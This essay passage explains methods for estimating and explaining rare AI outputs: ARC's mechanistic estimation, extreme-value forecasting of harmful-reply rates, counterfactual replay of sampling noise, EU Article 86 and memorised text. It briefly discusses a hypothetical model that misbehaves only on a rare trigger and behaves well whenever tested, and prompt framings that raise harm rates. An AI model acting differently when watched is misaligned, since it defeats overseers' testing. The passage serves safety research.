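ARC defends the principle with a circuit that reads 100 random bits. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.50, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be a coincidence, something in the circuit must account for it. Perhaps the circuit uses the same bit in several places. In the formula "(A and B) and (B and C)", for example, multiplying the probabilities of the two brackets gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because B appears in both. An explanation could point out the repeated bit.

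Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give an output of 1. The explanation only needs to specify which ten bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. This second case also shows why ARC doesn't expect to beat sampling in every case. If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator has to estimate the rest, and does only slightly better than sampling.

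### A calculation for wide random networks

The principle remains a conjecture, but ARC has a result for one kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each layer takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights and, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training. They wanted to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs are drawn from a bell curve.

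Their method never runs an input through the network. It passes a description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer instead. The description consists of cumulants, which come in orders:

- *First order*: the average of each activation.
- *Second order*: how much each activation varies, and how each pair varies together.
- *Third order and above*: how the distribution departs from a bell curve. For an exact bell curve, these are all zero.

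In a tiny example network, two inputs each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the first layer replaces negative values with zero, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The next layer subtracts half of the second from the first. The result has a mean of 0.399 − 0.5 × 0.399 = 0.199 and a variance of (1 + 0.25) × 0.341 = 0.426. If we treat this result as a bell curve and again replace negative values with zero, the mean is 0.372.

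The true average is 0.323. The estimate is off because a combination of only two such numbers isn't close to a bell curve. A layer of a wide network adds up hundreds of them, so its sums are much closer to a bell curve, and the higher cumulants correct most of the remaining error. Wu and colleagues show that tracking cumulants up to order K makes the average squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

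Each run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer, so reaching an error of ε by sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their best method reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε². The proof applies when the network's depth is fixed and the error is small (ε² of order 1/n² or less), and it assumes that each layer applies a polynomial instead of cutting off negative values.

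The experiments used the cut-off, and at a width of 256 the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because its program was unoptimised, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

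The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that its average output was the probability of a value above 3. Using as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one such event.

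### From random weights to trained ones

The calculation relies on the weights being random, but the networks people use are trained. Training creates structure, so a particular combination of many activations can matter far more than it would by chance. A method that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss that combination's effect. The 2032 model is an extreme case because its bad behaviour depends on several details occurring together.

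ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be a procedure that updates the explanation after each small change in training so that the estimates remain accurate. ARC wants to follow training because inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. *A Mike's-Eye View* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would.

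Another difficulty is that analysing a network cannot establish how often real users ask for help with homework. ARC would measure such facts from data and use mechanistic estimates only for the model. A former ARC researcher doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) that the two could be kept separate. The researcher argued that if we accept as a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", we could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it. ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation should assume only simple facts about the data and derive the model's behaviour from them. "This model always behaves well" doesn't qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This standard is clear, but ARC has not yet applied it to a trained language model.

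In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such predictions very likely exist. He gives a below 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the model, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

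### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Developers who need an estimate for a current model can instead extrapolate from samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt can have a small but measurable probability of leading to harm even if no harmful reply has yet occurred. For a specific harmful sentence, they calculate this probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They then forecast the highest such probability among many more prompts of the same kind.

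They give each prompt, with probability p, the score

−log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹.

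They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, and larger test sets gave better forecasts. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

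Many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm can together pose a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt. Their forecasts of the total risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 prompts.

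Their method already works on commercial models, unlike ARC's. But it assumes that untested prompts follow the same pattern as tested ones, an assumption that ARC's rule forbids. The test and the forecast also used the same kind of prompt, and the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. The assumption seems reasonable for many slightly different requests for the same instructions. It would fail for the 2032 model, because prompts without convincing evidence of the date could all have low scores, no matter how many a tester tried. The line also doesn't explain why the probabilities are what they are.

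### An explanation nobody can read

ARC's estimates would come with a reason, but perhaps not one a person could follow. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object, read only by an algorithm, that may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. One can object that such an account explains nothing to anyone. Hilton partly concedes this, saying that "explanation" is possibly a poor word for it.

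ARC's answer is to judge an explanation by what it makes possible. It has also proposed a way to measure how much an explanation accounts for, which doesn't depend on a reader. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

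| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin flip. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate removes more than half of that surprise, because an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs. The full pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one input to the last gate is always TRUE and the circuit always outputs TRUE.

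A list of all 256 outputs would also leave no surprise, but it would take 256 bits to write down. This measure therefore distinguishes an explanation from a record of results, which replaying a seeded run does not do. It also allows explanations that fall short of proof. ARC thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable because they must allow for every possible interaction between the parts. It prefers to assume that the parts don't interact until someone points out an interaction. An estimate can then be badly wrong if it overlooks a connection, for example when three conditions assumed to be independent always occur together.

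People can understand the circuit's explanation, so that example doesn't settle the objection. Woodward's view that an explanation shows what a result depends on is more helpful. Suppose an algorithm could calculate harm rates from an unreadable explanation of a chatbot. A tester could delete the sentence "I'm a nurse" from a prompt, calculate again, and learn that the sentence raises the harm rate from one in a billion to one in a million. Anyone can understand that class-level explanation, and it would be very hard to get by sampling. The tester would still not know why the sentence has this effect.

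When the harm rate rises from 1% to 5%, running each prompt a few hundred times is enough to reveal the same dependence. In that case, an unreadable derivation would add little to anyone's understanding, although it would come close to what Railton asked for.

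## Explaining a single output after it has occurred

A user who has just received a harmful reply may care more about that reply than about rates. Suppose the prompt contained the phrase "for a novel I'm writing". Testers run the prompt many times with and without the phrase, and find that 60% of replies are harmful with it and 30% without it. The phrase therefore raises the probability of a harmful reply. But the user wants to know whether leaving it out would have prevented this one, and the rates can't settle that because the model might have given a harmful reply anyway.

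*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains why the testers' results don't answer this, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. The testers intervened by changing something and watching what followed, whereas a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a past case. Two systems can respond identically to every intervention and still differ in what would have happened in a given run.

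### The probability of necessity

Pearl's term for what the user wants to know is the *probability of necessity*. As *WorldKernel* (2026) defines it, this is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a treatment, given that both the treatment and the outcome did occur. Here the treatment is the phrase:

probability of necessity = P(harmless without the phrase, given that the reply with the phrase was harmful)

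To calculate it, we can sort all the random draws the program might make by what they lead to with each prompt. Let a be the share that leads to a harmful reply either way. The measured rates fix the totals, so a determines everything else:

| | Harmful without the phrase | Harmless without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful with the phrase | a | 0.6 − a | 0.6 |
| Harmless with the phrase | 0.3 − a | 0.1 + a | 0.4 |
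| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The reply the user received was harmful, so its draws belong in the top row, and the probability of necessity is (0.6 − a)/0.6. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.3, and the probability of necessity lies between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate p with a phrase in the prompt and at rate q without it. Of the outputs that show the behaviour with the phrase, the(p − q)/p, or 0 if that is negative, is the lowest possible share that would not have shown it without the phrase. The highest possible share is (1 − q)/p, or 1 if that is greater than 1. The sentence "I'm a nurse" raised the harm rate from 1% to 5%, so at least 80%, and possibly all, of the harmful replies to that prompt would have been harmless without the sentence.

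More runs with new draws would measure the 0.6 and the 0.3 more precisely, but they would not reveal *a*, because a run with the phrase doesn't show what the same draws would have produced without it.

*WorldKernel* gives a similar example with rates of 0.7 and 0.5. If the treatment never prevents the outcome, the probability of necessity is 0.286. If the outcomes with and without the treatment are independent, it is 0.5. A Claude model that received the full tables answered 0.40 all five times. The paper calls 0.40 the answer for independent outcomes, but its own calculation gives 0.5 for that case. The data are consistent with any value from 0.286 to 0.714, including 0.40.

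### Replaying the noise

One way to get a definite answer is to keep the random draws and change only the prompt. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with Gumbel sampling, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The program stores the state of the random number generator at every position of the original text, so after an edit it can add the same random numbers to the network's new scores.

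They illustrate the idea with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, it might thank the user for asking. If it reuses the original draws, it says that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer.

We can apply this to the harmful reply by treating the whole reply as one draw between a harmful and a harmless token. The harmful token's score is higher than the harmless token's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, with the phrase, and lower by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, without it. Let d be the harmless token's random number minus the harmful token's. The reply is harmful with the phrase if d is below 0.41, and harmful without it if d is below −0.85.

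Leaving out the phrase would have prevented the harm if the recorded value of d was −0.2, but not if it was −1.5. If nobody recorded d, we know only that it was below 0.41, which is true of 60% of draws. In half of those draws, d is below −0.85, so the harm would have occurred even without the phrase. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.5, the lowest value the rates allow.

Ravfogel and colleagues have a method for texts when the noise wasn't recorded. They draw random numbers that would have made the model write exactly the same text, chosen so that the observed token has the highest total of score plus noise at each position. They then replay this noise through an altered network instead of an altered prompt. Changes meant to affect only how a model treats gender also altered unrelated completions.

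Replay favours the original output. Under a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability, another token can replace the original one only if the edit raised its probability by a larger factor than the original's. For example, suppose the model chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If the edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, replay always gives A again. The guarantee can fail when the program also limits the choice of tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replay always makes the original token more likely than it would be with new draws.

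When a reply has many tokens, replay may not give exactly 0.5. Suppose the phrase affects only the opening, which is "Sure" with probability 2/3 with the phrase and 1/6 without it, and otherwise "I". After "Sure", 80% of replies are harmful, and after "I", 20%. The overall rates are again 0.6 and 0.3. Removing the phrase switches half of all runs from "Sure" to "I". If different tokens decide the outcome after "I" than after "Sure", their random numbers are unrelated. The share of runs that turn from harmful to harmless is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability of necessity is 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53.

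### Sampling afresh

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks all this is usually unnecessary. To find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt, one can run it on that prompt. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. Under it, the probability of necessity is 0.7, because 70% of replies without the phrase are harmless.

The main argument is that developers intend a language model to produce tokens with certain probabilities, and that how the program makes the draws is an implementation detail. Beckers imagines a program that uses the time it runs as its random seed. If that detail counted, "What if the prompt had been different?" could have a different answer from "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?", even though the day is irrelevant.

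If we treat the draws as truly random, Beckers can prove that fresh sampling gives the right answer. The proof assumes that a past run is evidence only about what the model does in the contexts that occurred in that run. Every token depends on the whole context, including the prompt, so changing the prompt makes every later context new. The past run is therefore no evidence about what the model does in those contexts.

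Beckers also objects that the Gumbel method assumes more than stability. In an example with three possible outputs, the original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model produces the second. A new prompt would give them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows either the first or the third output under the new prompt, but replay gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, a shift that nothing in the output distributions justifies.

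Fresh sampling works on any model, including commercial ones whose sampling programs are secret. It also suits a search for edits that change the outcome, because a method that favours the original output makes such edits harder to find.

However, suppose deleting a comma leaves the harm rate at 60%. Fresh sampling still gives a 40% chance that deleting it would have prevented the harmful reply. If the harm rate were 5% with or without the comma, that chance would be 95%. The claim that the reply would probably have been harmless without the comma would then be true in Beckers's sense, even though the comma explains nothing. The phrase's contribution is its 0.7 minus the comma's 0.4. The result, 0.3, is just the difference between the harm rates with and without the phrase, which the testers already knew.

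Replay works better for the comma, at least for a single draw. If the probabilities don't change, the output doesn't either, so the comma's probability of necessity is 0.

For people who want stability, Beckers offers a compromise that excludes the outputs stability forbids and samples afresh from the rest. This also gives 0 for the comma. But if deleting the comma lowered the harm rate from 60% to 59.9%, stability would no longer exclude a harmless reply, and the answer would jump to 0.401. Replay would give about 0.002, which seems much more sensible for so small a change.

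### Three programs with the same rates

The disagreement is partly about which facts count. Two prompts with harm rates of 0.6 and 0.3 are compatible with sampling programs that would have treated the user's reply quite differently. We can picture each draw as a dart thrown at a line again, with one piece for the harmful token and one for the harmless token:

| How the program draws | Harmful either way | Harmful only with the phrase | Probability of necessity |
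|---|---|---|---|
| Same dart, harmful token always first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| New dart for each prompt | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Same dart, likelier token first | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

In the last row, the harmful token covers the line from 0 to 0.6 when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, the harmless token is more likely, so it comes first and covers 0 to 0.7. Every dart that led to a harmful reply now leads to a harmless one. This case is realistic because sorting tokens by probability makes it easy to keep only the most likely ones.

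A developer could estimate the probability of necessity for a particular program by running the prompt with and without the phrase on each of a thousand seeds. The estimate is the number of seeds that lead to harm only with the phrase, divided by the number that lead to harm with it. The result would be specific to that program, since rewriting the sampling code could change the probability of necessity from 0.5 to 1 without changing any output's probability.

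The output distributions therefore show that the phrase doubled the harm rate, and that at least half of the harmful replies would have been harmless without it. They don't show whether the user's reply was one of those. The 30% rate is enough for someone who wants to know what will happen when the user sends the prompt again without the phrase. Someone debugging a single run of a program can get the relevant answer from the noise recorded during that run.

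Even people who reject replay as an account of what would have happened can use it to measure a difference in rates with fewer runs, an application that Beckers credits to Benz and colleagues. Suppose the rate of harmful replies falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and replay turns no harmless reply into a harmful one. Then 47 pairs of runs with shared noise measure the difference as precisely as 100 pairs with separate noise. The saving will usually be smaller for long texts.

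McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use replay in *Gumbel Machine* to show students an improved version of their own work. Their program infers noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then prompts the model for a better version and replays the noise. Multiplying the noise by a chosen number controls how close the new version stays to the original. The bias towards the original is an advantage here because the new version is meant to resemble the student's text.

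### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give some people a legal right to an explanation of a single decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the organisation that used the system provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

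It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right before 2 December 2027. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended it in July 2026, postponed several provisions but not Article 86. However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those used in hiring or education. The rules that classify those systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

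Systems already in use by that date may be exempt from it for longer. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Act will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece arguing that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

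Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. One applicant's CV has a two-year gap in employment. The model recommends rejection in 60% of runs on this CV, and in 30% of runs when the gap is removed. The employer runs the model once, gets a recommendation to reject, and follows it. The employer can truthfully say that the gap doubled the probability of rejection, but can't tell from these rates whether the applicant would have got an interview without the gap.

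There is also a 40% chance that another run on the same CV would have recommended an interview. The applicant would surely want to know this, although Article 86 doesn't mention random draws. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who knows that chance played a part could ask for the decision to rest on more than one run.

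Running the model 101 times and following the majority would also make the decision easier to explain. The employer would then reject this CV about 98% of the time and would almost never reject the same CV without the gap. The probability of necessity would therefore be close to 1 whatever one assumes about the noise. The employer could tell the applicant that the gap led to the rejection, because the decision would depend on the rejection rate instead of one draw.

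### Memorised text

Some single outputs are nearly certain before the model generates them. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) discuss memorised text, meaning passages to which training has given an unusually high probability. They compare this to a die that lands on 3 in 95% of throws. Given the start of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, up to "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B assigns a very high probability to the correct next token at each following step. By always choosing the most likely token, researchers got it to reproduce almost the whole book, and the differences were mostly in formatting and spelling.

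In such a case one can predict the exact wording, and Hempel's kind of explanation works for a single output. The model wrote the next sentence of the book because the prompt contained the preceding text, and this model almost always continues that text the same way.

When the program samples, a long text can be unlikely even if each of its tokens is nearly certain. If every token of a passage has a probability of 0.999, the model writes 100 tokens exactly in about 90% of runs, but 100,000 tokens, roughly a short novel, in fewer than one in 10⁴³ runs. The passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduced in one run in seven had an average probability per token of about 0.96.

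But we can still explain such a passage even though its probability was low. Without any copy of *The Great Gatsby* in its training data, a model would have practically no chance of writing fifty consecutive tokens of the book. With q close to zero, the probability of necessity is close to 1, even though p is only 0.14. So we can be almost certain that the passage appeared because the model had trained on a copy of it, although we couldn't have predicted that it would appear in that run. Untreated syphilis explains paresis in the same way. We can't tell from this which copy was responsible, since many websites quote famous books.

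Courts must now decide whether a model that can produce such passages itself contains a copy of the work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract from the model, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.) Under that approach, one reproduced passage would be evidence of a copy, but a court would also need to know how easily and how often the model reproduces the work, which is a question about a class of outputs.
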